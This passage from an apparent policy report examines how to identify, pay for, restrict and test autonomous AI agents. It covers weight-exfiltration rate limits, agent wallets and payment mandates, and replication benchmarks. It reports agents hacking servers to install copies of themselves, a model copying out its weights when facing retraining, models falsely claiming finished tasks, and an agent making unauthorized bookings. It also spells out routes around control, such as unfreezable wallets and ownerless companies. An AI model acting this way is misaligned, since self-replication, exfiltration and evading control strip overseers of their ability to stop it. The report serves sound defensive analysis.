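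Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents within companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible place to start because a company controls both its agents and the systems they use. But the project will be of little help to a website visited by an agent like MJ Rathbun. NIST acknowledges in its post that businesses serving the public may struggle to tell an agent from a person, especially when a customer has given the agent a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to sign in, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

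### Recognising other people's agents

Websites often have to identify bots from information the bots provide. A program visiting a website sends a short label called a user-agent string, which for OpenAI's web crawler includes "GPTBot". The website can publish a file, robots.txt, listing pages that programs with certain labels should not visit. South and colleagues consider such labels too hard to verify and describe robots.txt as a guide rather than a rule. They would still use the file to direct agents to a separate entrance for presenting credentials.

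Signed requests would make the label much harder to fake. A company that runs a bot publishes one key and uses a matching secret key to sign every request. The website checks the signature against the published key, so nobody without the secret key can pose as that company's bot. GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, has suggested a related idea to NIST, tying an agent's name to a web domain. A valid signature proves who sent a request but not that the sender means well, and a bot posing as a person can leave its requests unsigned.

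Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposes giving each running instance of an AI system its own ID, much as each Boeing 747 has one. Anyone dealing with the system could use the ID to look up information about it. Chan considers IDs most worthwhile where a system can have a large effect on the world, for instance by making payments or contacting people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes how an ID could link an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that deployed it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that investigators could also use IDs to act against one harmful agent and leave the others running, but warns that criminals could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

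An agent ID might have led Scott Shambaugh to MJ Rathbun's operator within hours, but an operator who took such care to stay hidden would hardly have volunteered one. IDs can limit unwilling operators only if services turn away agents without IDs, and to do that, services must be able to tell agents from people.

### Proving that a user is a person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) considers tools that would let people prove online that they are real people while protecting their privacy. An issuer would confirm that an applicant is a person and provide a digital credential, which the holder could show to websites without giving a name.

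A person could still lend the credential to an agent, so it wouldn't keep agents out altogether, but it could limit their number. If each person could get only one credential and a website allowed one account per credential, an operator who wanted a thousand accounts would need the help of a thousand people. A CAPTCHA can't impose this limit, because the same program can solve one for every account.

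Privacy is the most common worry about systems that require people to prove something before using a website. South and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own proposal, since an identity provider that handles every sign-in can see which services a person's agents use and build a detailed profile. They suggest sharing fewer logs and giving each service a different identifier for the same user, so that services can't easily combine their records. Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed digital document that the holder shows directly to a service. It can disclose one fact, such as being over 18, and keep the rest private. Software for these credentials is less mature, particularly for revoking them, and South and colleagues expect a mixture of identity providers and verifiable credentials to be the most practical.

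These replies are good, but more privacy makes agents harder to trace, as with identity checks on cloud customers. A forum that mainly wants to stop one operator from opening thousands of accounts can use an anonymous credential. A hosting company that may have to find the person responsible for an agent needs a name, or at least an issuer that will reveal it under a court order.

Requiring credentials would also exclude some people. An issuer that insists on a passport and a recent phone excludes anyone who lacks either. Accepting several kinds of evidence from several issuers would help, but each additional issuer makes it easier to get a false credential or a second one. Websites that admit only people would also exclude anyone who can't use them without an agent. South and colleagues mention Australia's age limit for social media, which requires proof of age and may block useful agents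 by accident. They would let an agent in if it could show that a verified person had authorised it, which works well but only for people who have a credential.

### Keeping the weights from leaving

A developer that hosts its own model can cut off an agent in seconds, but only while nobody else has the weights. If someone steals a copy of the weights, or an agent sends one out, the developer loses that control.

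*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels of protection. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a developer at Level 1 can defend itself only against amateurs. Level 3 is meant to protect against criminal groups and insiders, and Level 5 against a state that has made the developer its top target. A developer has to guard against many methods of attack at once. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*.

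Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its model weights in 2025 under its own ASL-3 standard, which is separate from RAND's Level 3 despite the similar name. It designed the protections to stop non-state attackers. They include control over the software on employees' computers, a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems.

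Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that its limits on outgoing data rely on the large size of model weights. An unusually large transfer stands out, and the company can block it before it finishes. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the system. To set the limits, the company also had to learn how data leaves its systems, which made attacks easier to detect.

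The calculation is simple:

time to leave = size ÷ permitted rate

| What leaves | Size | At 10 MB a second | At 100 KB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model as large as Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 43 hours | 180 days |
| The same model, heavily compressed | 817 GB | 23 hours | 95 days |
| A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 15 GB | 25 minutes | 42 hours |
| A million customer records of 1 KB each | 1 GB | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |
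| A file of passwords | 10 KB | 1 millisecond | 0.1 seconds |

The limit gives defenders time, about a hundred times as much for a large model as for a small one. Suppose a security team needs a week to notice a slow theft. A limit below 2.6 MB a second would keep a thief from copying the whole 1.56 TB model in that week, while the 15 GB model would need a limit below 25 KB a second. Compression can halve the copying time, so a developer should base the calculation on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

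A developer has to set the limit high enough to let its customers' answers out. A token takes up roughly 4 bytes of text, so a rack that writes 400,000 tokens a second sends out about 1.6 MB a second. At that rate, sending out the large model would take 11 days, and the small one less than three hours. The 670 racks in a 100-megawatt data centre would together send out over 1 GB a second, enough to send out the large model in 24 minutes, so a single limit for the whole building would be of little use. The developer needs a tight limit on each machine that holds the weights, and an alarm triggered by their combined traffic.

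The limits cannot protect model weights that are already public, such as those of Kimi K3. An operator of such a model may still want a limit to protect customer records, but the table shows that it would have to be very strict. No practical limit is low enough to protect passwords and keys, so operators have to rely on short lifetimes and quick revocation.

The main advances published since 2025 are a detailed standard for the top of RAND's five-level scale and RAND's extension of the scale to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains the first revision of the standard, which is for data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. Algorithmic insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. At a limit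 of 100 KB a second, it would take six months to copy out a 1.56 TB model but about a second to copy out a ten-page description of how to train a better one.

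## Allowing and restricting payments by agents

An agent with the right credentials may still have to pay to use a service. Most agents spend from an account that belongs to a person or company, who can limit the amount or cancel the card. An agent can also pay in digital currency from a wallet that isn't in anyone's name. These payments don't go through a bank, but someone still has to put money in the wallet, and the service has to accept the currency.

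### Why banks need a name

Before a US bank opens an account for a person, it must collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify them. For a company, it generally has to identify everyone who owns at least 25% and one individual who controls or manages the business. The bank uses these names to check sanctions lists, report suspicious payments and decide who gets money back after a fraud.

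Software can't supply these details, so an agent that pays through a bank uses somebody else's account. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses a related problem, which is that payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent clicks instead, the seller can't tell whether the user wanted the purchase or the model made a mistake, and it is unclear who should bear the loss if it did.

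### Approving each purchase

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a card number, but anyone who steals the number from the agent can shop with it too. Card networks can instead issue a payment token, a substitute card number that they link to the real card and can restrict.

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, use such tokens through ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes a purchase:

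1. The user adds a card to the wallet once.
2. The agent finds the goods and prepares an order.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the order with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan.
4. The card network provides a token with its own number, security code and expiry date.
5. The business charges the token, and the charge goes to the real card. Neither the business nor the agent sees the real number.

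OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the security check applies to every purchase. An agent whose user has died therefore can't buy anything through the wallet unless someone else can pass the check. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user agreed to.

Meta's agent, Muse, has similar limits. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), a user can close the app while Muse compares products, but must approve each purchase separately, even at a shop they have already connected. One of its payment methods is a virtual card from Stripe that works only for the approved purchase. GeekRadar points out that an order for the wrong shoe size can still show the right price, so the user has to check the order details as well as the total.

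An agent can commit its user to things that approval at checkout doesn't cover. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports that Meta employees told the company Muse had taken actions they hadn't requested, including a booking. A restaurant reservation, for example, may cost nothing unless the guest fails to turn up, so a payment check wouldn't be triggered when the agent books it. Operators need a separate approval rule for such commitments.

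Sellers can also refuse payments by agents. Pogorelec warns that businesses' fraud filters may block payments made through ChatGPT Wallet (*ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, 2026). Albu reports that Shopify opened its checkout to Meta's Muse AI, while Amazon blocked the agent from its shopping site (*Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, 2026).

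Approving every purchase takes time, and OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate more of the process, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). When nobody reviews each order, the payment system itself has to check that the user would have allowed it.

### Approving a purchase in advance

AP2 does this with mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Suppose a user wants size 42 running shoes for at most $120 and doesn't want to hear about it again until they arrive. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go as follows:

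1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. They list the user's conditions, an expiry time and a public key that identifies the agent.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no language model involved, shows the mandates to the user and obtains a signature.
3. The agent chooses a pair of shoes, and the shop sends a signed checkout with the exact items and price.
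4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this order. Each contains a fingerprint of the checkout, so nobody can substitute a different order.
5. The company that provides the payment method compares the closed payment mandate with the user's conditions and, if they match, releases a payment credential.
6. The shop compares the order with the user's conditions, and its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout.
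7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

Older descriptions of AP2 call its mandates "intent" and "cart" mandates. If the user is present for the purchase, they see the final order and sign the closed mandates themselves.

AP2 requires every company to make these checks with ordinary code, even if a language model handles the rest of its communication. If a hidden instruction on a website causes the agent to order a $900 pair, the payment provider will reject the order because it exceeds $120. The checks cover only the conditions the user specified, so if the user forgot to give a size, a pair in size 38 would pass.

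Reusing a mandate is a more serious problem. Under AP2, an agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to stop one open mandate from paying for several orders, but it relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. A manipulated agent might take the same $120 mandate to five shops and spend $600. Each shop would see one valid order, but the payment provider would see all five, so it should keep count and refuse every order after the first.

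AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. This limits how long an agent can keep buying after its operator has died or lost interest.

A spending cap limits the damage when other checks fail:

largest loss = cap per period × number of periods before someone notices

AgentPay402, a Japanese service in early testing, lets agents buy data with JPYC, a digital token worth one yen. According to FinWave Japan's *x402、AIエージェント向け決済「AgentPay402」α版でPolygon上のJPYC決済を開始* (2026), the service allows 15 JPYC per payment and 150 JPYC in 24 hours. A user who noticed a problem after a week would have lost at most 1,050 yen, or about $7. Stripe's default limit for website hosting lets an agent spend $100 a month with one provider, and the agent could spend all of it on the first day. A low monthly cap therefore works better with a daily cap as well.

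### Following a payment without a bank

An agent can hold digital money without a bank by using a self-custodied wallet, a cryptographic key that controls money recorded on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). A program can create such a wallet instantly, without giving anyone a name. Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency. The most important is USDC, which the American company Circle issues and exchanges for dollars.

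The best-known system for such payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Cloudflare developed and launched in May 2025. It uses a long-neglected web code, 402, which means "Payment Required". Abstract, a blockchain network, shows the order of events:

1. The agent asks a server for something that costs money, such as a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the coin it accepts and the address to pay.
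3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount to that address. The authorisation has a time limit and a number that works only once, so nobody can use it to take a second payment.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server asks a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain on its behalf, to verify the payment.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, which moves the coins and confirms the payment.
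7. The server delivers the forecast.

In Abstract's example the price is 10,000 units. USDC counts in millionths of a dollar, so 10,000 units of it would be one cent.

The server receives the agent's wallet address, but these steps don't require a name or check whether a human approved the payment. The x402 specification covers the format of payments, the facilitator's role and protection against reuse. A seller can still require a login before accepting payment, and a wallet can require a person's signature. For example, AgentPay402 uses x402, but when Muse bought data through AgentPay402, the user had to sign with their own wallet. Using x402 is therefore not evidence that an agent controls its own money.

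A buyer takes more risk paying by blockchain transfer than by card. A card network can reverse a charge when goods never arrive, but a confirmed blockchain transfer is final unless the seller chooses to refund it. *A402* (2026) points out that facilitators send payments without checking that the seller has done the work, and it proposes a system that ties payment to the work.

### What still limits an agent with its own wallet

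Qu and colleagues argue that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the blockchain, which makes wallets essential to a self-sustaining agent. They are right about the wallet, but the agent also needs money it can spend. Several things can prevent that:

- Someone has to fund the wallet or buy what the agent sells. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 25,163 paid services in x402's main catalogue. The payments for them went to only 811 addresses, of which 624 had ever received any. Half of these had earned less than $4 in total, about enough to run the $88-a-day agent from the earlier example for an hour.
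- Sellers have to accept the coin. Some services sell model output for cryptocurrency, including OpenRouter, and a few cloud companies rent out servers the same way. An agent that needs a company which accepts only cards must find a person or another business to pay for it.
- The issuer can freeze the coin. Circle can block an address, after which the USDC there can't move. In August 2022 it froze about $75,000 at addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of digital money, after the US government imposed sanctions.
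- A facilitator can refuse to submit a payment. The largest one handles 64% of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain where most x402 activity takes place. But Cloudflare describes facilitators as optional, so a willing seller can submit the payment itself.
- Exchanges check identity when someone turns coins into bank money. An agent that earns coins and spends them on servers can avoid this step altogether.

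Freezing is the only one of these measures that works against money an agent already has. The issuer must learn which address to block before the agent moves its coins or swaps them for a currency such as ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. Swapping makes the money less useful to the agent, because ether's price fluctuates and few x402 sellers take it. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC.

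When an agent makes copies of itself, the arrangement of wallets also affects how easily people can stop them. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. All copies can share one wallet, which lets the developer stop them by withdrawing the funds. Each copy can have its own wallet and keep everything it earns. Alternatively, each copy can keep what it needs and send part of the surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer an arrangement that pays them. That would help investigators, who could freeze the shared wallet and trace the payments to a person. If the copies had independent wallets, investigators would have to freeze each one separately.

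### Holding a key and owning the money

Whoever has a wallet's key can spend the money in it, but may not legally own that money. Suppose a woman deposits $5,000 in stablecoins in a wallet whose key only her agent can use, and then dies. The money probably belongs to her estate, but her executor can't move it. The agent can still spend it, although an agent can't legally own money. Her heirs could ask Circle, the coins' issuer, to freeze them, but they would need evidence that the wallet was hers, and Circle may insist on a court order.

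In the few public cases that come close to an agent controlling its own money, people kept much of the control. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, became famous in 2024 after the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Strangers later sent it digital tokens that were briefly worth millions of dollars. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet and reviewed the bot's posts.

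In an October 2024 experiment, the AI group Nous Research and the blockchain research company Flashbots placed an agent in a trusted execution environment and gave it an X account and a wallet whose credentials they could not read. They built in a timer that would later return the account to them. People had written the agent's program and supplied its machine, and X could have suspended its account at any time.

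In Spore.fun, the experiment with sealed agents that *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites, agents raised money by issuing tokens for people to trade. The agents held their own keys, but they depended on human speculators for income and on human developers for the rules that governed how agents could copy themselves. Speculation is also an unreliable source of long-term income because traders lose interest.

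The two experiments with sealed agents show that software can hold a key and keep it from its developers, but both depend on hardware that researchers have since broken into with the TEE.fail attack. In none of the three cases did an agent cover its costs through useful work for long after people stopped helping it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, places self-sustaining agents that fund themselves with blockchain revenue among the least explored designs.

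Botao Amber Hu and colleagues, who interviewed people building decentralised agents in 2025, describe a conflict between removing human control and relying on language models that still make mistakes. For example, a developer who can't take the agent's key also can't stop the agent from sending all its money to a fraudster.

### What the law says

An AI agent is not a legal person in the United States. Idaho ruled out legal personality for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the usual position, in which software carries out the action but the legal principal, the party it acts for, is still a human or an institution.

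Contracts made by software can nevertheless be valid. Under the E-SIGN Act, a US law from 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" took part in making it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. When a Dot buys shoes for its user, the purchase can be attributed to that user. If an agent has no operator, a court may find that the contract binds nobody, and a seller who has already delivered would have nobody to sue.

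Liability also falls on people. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm. The law makes it harder for operators to disclaim responsibility for what their agents do, but a victim who doesn't know who the operator is can't use it to get compensation.

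It is less clear who pays when an agent buys something its user didn't want. US rules protect bank customers against unauthorised electronic transfers. But if a customer gives someone their card or password, the rules generally don't cover transfers by that person until the customer has told the bank to stop them. The rules were written for people, so a bank and its customer could disagree over whether an agent counts as such a person. Signed mandates would at least settle what the user had approved.

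#### A company with no people in it

Companies are legal persons, so an agent that controlled a company could in effect own property and sign contracts. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law may already allow this. A person would set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that the company must follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member.

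Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI and liability, disputes this. Under the uniform act that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, and Scherer doubts that courts would accept such an obvious trick. Supporters reply that the operating agreement might override the 90-day rule, or that two companies could own each other so that each always had a member. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, thinks companies run by algorithms are possible and dangerous, partly because states and countries compete for company registrations and only one has to permit such companies.

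American courts seem more likely to accept Scherer's view, because judges can consider a statute's purpose as well as its wording. But the dispute has a limited effect on payments, since a US bank needs the name of an individual who controls the company, and an empty company has no such person. Someone could pose as that individual, but the bank and the police would then have a person to question.

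#### Stablecoin law

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025 and is due to take effect by January 2027, regulates companies that issue stablecoins. It treats them as financial institutions, so they must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. It also requires them to have the technical ability to freeze coins and comply with lawful orders, which Circle already had.

The identity check covers the issuer's customers, such as businesses that exchange dollars for new coins. An agent that receives coins from another wallet usually has no account with the issuer, so the check doesn't cover it. The Act therefore helps authorities stop an agent from moving money more than it helps them identify the money's owner.

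European rules go somewhat further, requiring a cryptocurrency company to verify that a customer owns or controls a self-custodied wallet when more than €1,000 moves between the company and that wallet. An agent's typical payment is far below this amount, and payments between two self-custodied wallets don't involve such a company.

### How much agents really buy

Reported totals for x402 range from millions of dollars to billions, mostly because analysts count different things. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that on a blockchain, an x402 payment looks the same as any other USDC transfer made with a signed authorisation. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted all such transfers on five blockchains and got a total of $2.6 billion for August 2026. Almost 90% of that money passed through a single contract for moving money between blockchains. Agents on two of the blockchains,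 Base and Polygon, made about 70% of the transfers but spent only about $57,000, or less than half a cent per transfer.

Ling and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting only payments that known facilitators had submitted. On Base, this reduced the total from $772 million to $44 million, in 137 million payments between September 2025 and June 2026. They then traced where the money came from and where it went:

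- 21% of the payments were fictitious. Either a wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a closed group and never left. These made up 54% of the value.
- 64% were internal. The payer and recipient belonged to the same group of linked wallets, though some money left the group. These made up 17% of the value.
- The other 15% reached someone outside any group that Ling and colleagues could identify. These made up 29% of the value.

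Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. In another case, an operator divided money among 337 wallets, which made 32 million payments to the operator's main address. Of the $415,765 that arrived, 98% went back to the wallet that had supplied it. The operation cost about $7,000.

Services with more payments place higher in public rankings, and extra payments cost almost nothing because the facilitator covers the blockchain fee. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and the largest sustained fall in activity began the same day. Some of the biggest groups of wallets also shut down around then, so Ling and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall the fee caused.

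Genuine spending by independent buyers on Base was between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only payments to services listed in the catalogue from payers with no visible connection to them. The upper figure includes all spending that Ling and colleagues couldn't prove was fictitious. The range is wide because some groups of linked wallets may belong to companies that hold money for real customers, and private services don't appear in the catalogue.

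Even a genuine purchase may not come from an agent, because any program can use x402. Hodge, who works at the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, tried to identify which payments came from agents. He started with a total of $52.7 million across three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two wallets, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then looked for payers that behaved like agents, making small payments at varying prices. His strict test also required payers to have been active over several months and either to have paid more than one seller or to be listed in a public register of agents.

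Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money passed these tests, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The true share could be higher, because an agent that buys the same data at the same price every hour would look like an ordinary script. Ling and colleagues found that customers of advertised services were much more active at some hours than others, as people are, while the fictitious payers were equally active at all hours. Many of the real customers may therefore be people using a tool.

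| Source | What it counts | Total | After removing doubtful payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | All payments of this form on five blockchains, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $57,000 by agents on Base and Polygon |
| Ling and colleagues | Known facilitators on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $188,000 to $20.3 million, by agents or others |
| Hodge | Known facilitators on three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $150,000 to $1.9 million that looks like agents |

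Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15 million for x402, between these extremes. It also reports that a rival system from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

Hodge puts recent spending by agents at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, enough to run only two to four of the $88-a-day agents around the clock. Payments through x402 are therefore not proof of a large economy of independent agents. But low volume doesn't make the system harmless, because a single agent needs very little money and can also pay by sending coins directly, without x402.

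### Open payments or identified agents

Supporters of open payment systems argue that identity checks don't suit the purchases agents make. *A402* notes that an agent may have no legal identity, deal with sellers it has never encountered, and need to pay separately for every small service. Cards handle such payments badly, since a fixed fee of 30 cents would raise the price of a one-cent forecast to 31 cents. Checking a passport for each new seller would cost even more, and every seller would then have to protect a file of its customers' names.

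Letting people pay without giving their name also helps those who can't get a bank account or whose government might punish them for what they read. These are good reasons not to require a name for every payment, but they apply more strongly to buying a one-cent forecast than to renting a server.

Supporters of identity checks argue that there is currently no one to hold responsible for agents' payments. Hodge points out that public registers of agents are voluntary, most agents' owners don't use them, and no person reviews a payment before it goes through. Ordinary financial monitoring is also poorly suited to small, frequent payments. At the average x402 payment of about 27 cents, an agent could make more than 3,700 payments before it reached $1,000. A system that flags large transfers would miss them, while one that flags frequent transfers would raise alarms constantly.

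*Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, modeled on the checks banks make on customers. A seller or payment company would find out which person or institution is behind an agent, what the agent is allowed to do and how it has behaved before. The paper argues that such limits make agents more useful, because people can safely delegate more to an agent that can't exceed its instructions. AP2 supports this argument, since a user who can limit an agent to one pair of shoes at $120 has much less reason to approve every step.

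A compromise would allow small anonymous payments and require identification above some limit, but a per-wallet limit is easy to avoid. With a limit of $10 a day, an agent with 1,000 wallets could spend $10,000 a day anonymously. The personhood credentials described earlier could make the limit apply per person rather than per wallet.

A more practical rule sets the identity requirement by what the agent is buying. A website that sells forecasts for a cent each has little reason to know its customers. A company that rents out servers with eight accelerators has a strong reason to, whether the customer pays by card or in USDC, and it makes few enough sales to check each one. An agent with plenty of money would still need a person's name to rent the hardware for a very large model. Like other identity checks on rentals, this rule would limit an agent built on a small model much less.

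## Testing whether the limits hold

An identity check on server rentals limits agents only if they can't pass it, avoid it or get a machine some other way. The check's designers can reason about whether agents could do any of these things, or have an agent try them under supervision.

### Designing a test

A test needs a precise statement of what the limit should prevent. For example, "An agent with $10,000 and no human helper can't rent an eight-accelerator server from us within 30 days" specifies the agent's resources, the forbidden result and a period. "We verify our customers" is too vague to test. The right measurement depends on the limit's purpose. If the limit should prevent something, testers count how often agents succeed at it. If it should slow agents down, they measure the added time and cost. If it should make agents traceable, they give an investigator one of the agent's accounts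 and see whether the investigator can trace it to a person who can stop the agent.

Testing each control separately shows which ones stop an agent. For a server rental, the controls might be the identity check, the payment check, the monitoring and the procedure for closing an account. Testers should confirm that each control is switched on and that genuine customers can get past it, because a check that rejects everyone would also stop every agent in the test.

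The whole chain of steps needs to be tested, as well as each step separately. An agent that passes each of ten steps 90% of the time completes all ten in only 35% of attempts, but in 90% if it can try each step twice. It may also find a route that avoids several steps, which tests of individual steps would not reveal.

Testers also have to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. To measure capability, they tell the model to break the limit, give it a good harness and turn off its safeguards. To measure tendency, which researchers also call propensity, they give it ordinary work, leave a way around the limit open and watch whether the model takes it. The two combine roughly as

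expected breaches = tasks × chance of trying × chance of success when trying

Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks a month, tries to get around a limit in one of every 1,000, and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts. Its operator should expect ten breaches a month. If the operator wants the agent to break the limit, the agent will almost always try, and the number of breaches will depend almost entirely on its ability to succeed.

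### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the first broad set of component tests, *RepliBench*, in 2025. It measures the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. It has 65 tasks in 20 families, and most of the tasks use simulated versions of outside services.

| Skill | Example task | Results in 2025 |
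|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money and computing power | Open a simulated AWS account; pass a simple identity check | Good at renting machines and handling cryptocurrency; no model passed the identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights out of a protected system | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Setting up copies | Start a copy on another machine that can then do the same | Models struggled |
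| Persisting | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Models struggled |

AISI tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. The score is generous because it counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If a model's chance of success on each attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in ten is

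1 − (1 − p)^10

This reaches 50% when p is 6.7%, so a model can score 50% on a task that it fails 14 times out of 15. That is a reasonable way to score an agent that can retry freely, but not one that loses its account after one failure.

For the identity check, a model had to produce a selfie and a matching photo of a made-up ID. AISI concluded that agents would find it very hard to use ordinary financial services without human helpers. It also expected later models to do much better, because image generators had improved since the test. Failure on this test is therefore poor evidence about models in late 2026.

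Some low scores may reflect how the models tended to behave rather than what they were able to do. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. An agent willing to carry out the whole task might have scored higher.

AISI meant RepliBench mainly to show when a model can't replicate itself. A model that lacks any skill replication requires probably can't do it, but passing every component wouldn't prove that a model can. This reasoning holds only if every skill tested is necessary. An agent that breaks into someone else's server needs no account, payment or ID, so it could fail the identity check every time and still make copies of itself.

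### Palisade's replication study

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested that route from start to finish in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a server and install a working copy of a model and a harness there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

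| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |

The weights of Claude and GPT stay on their developers' servers, so the test measured how well these models could install an open-weight model on an unfamiliar machine, not how well they could copy themselves. Only the Qwen models copied themselves in full, and Qwen3.6-27B did so on a single A100, an older data-centre accelerator. Air and colleagues say its success rate matched GPT-5.4's, but with so few runs, the true rate for either model could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

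The laboratory setup gave the models a lot of help. Palisade built each target with one simple flaw, no defences and a stored login that gave access to the rest of the machine. The servers had accelerators with enough memory to run the copy. The instructions named the target and told the model to replicate. For the Qwen models, the researchers also divided the work between two agents so that neither would run out of space for its prompt. Air and colleagues did not test whether a model could find reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable accelerators, which they think would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

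Results for successive versions of the same model are the most useful for setting limits. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6% of runs. Opus 4.5, released that November, took full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, but got a copy working in only 6 of them, or 16%. Three months later, Opus 4.6 reached 81%. Anyone relying on agents being bad at installing models would have lost most of that protection in one release.

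Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. Starting from a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers had prepared each machine and arranged for each copy to find the next target. One completed chain proves that this is possible but is little evidence of how often it would work. In a more controlled series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first target to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If every copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would succeed at all three targets.

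Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes needed for a copy with the ten days that companies typically take to detect an intrusion. The comparison is worrying, but it doesn't establish that an agent would persist. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent persists only if new copies appear faster than others remove them. Palisade measured the speed of copying under easy conditions, and nobody in the study was trying to remove the copies.

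### Whether models try without being told

Refusals give some information about a model's tendencies but little reassurance. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of runs. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs at the first target, none at the second and 78% at the third, and researchers could often avoid a refusal by describing the task differently. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse.

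A model that refuses an instruction to replicate might still try to do so without one. Air and colleagues report that a December 2025 AISI review found that models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. A model's tendency to replicate therefore depends on its circumstances, so testers have to measure it in conditions close to those in which the agent will work.

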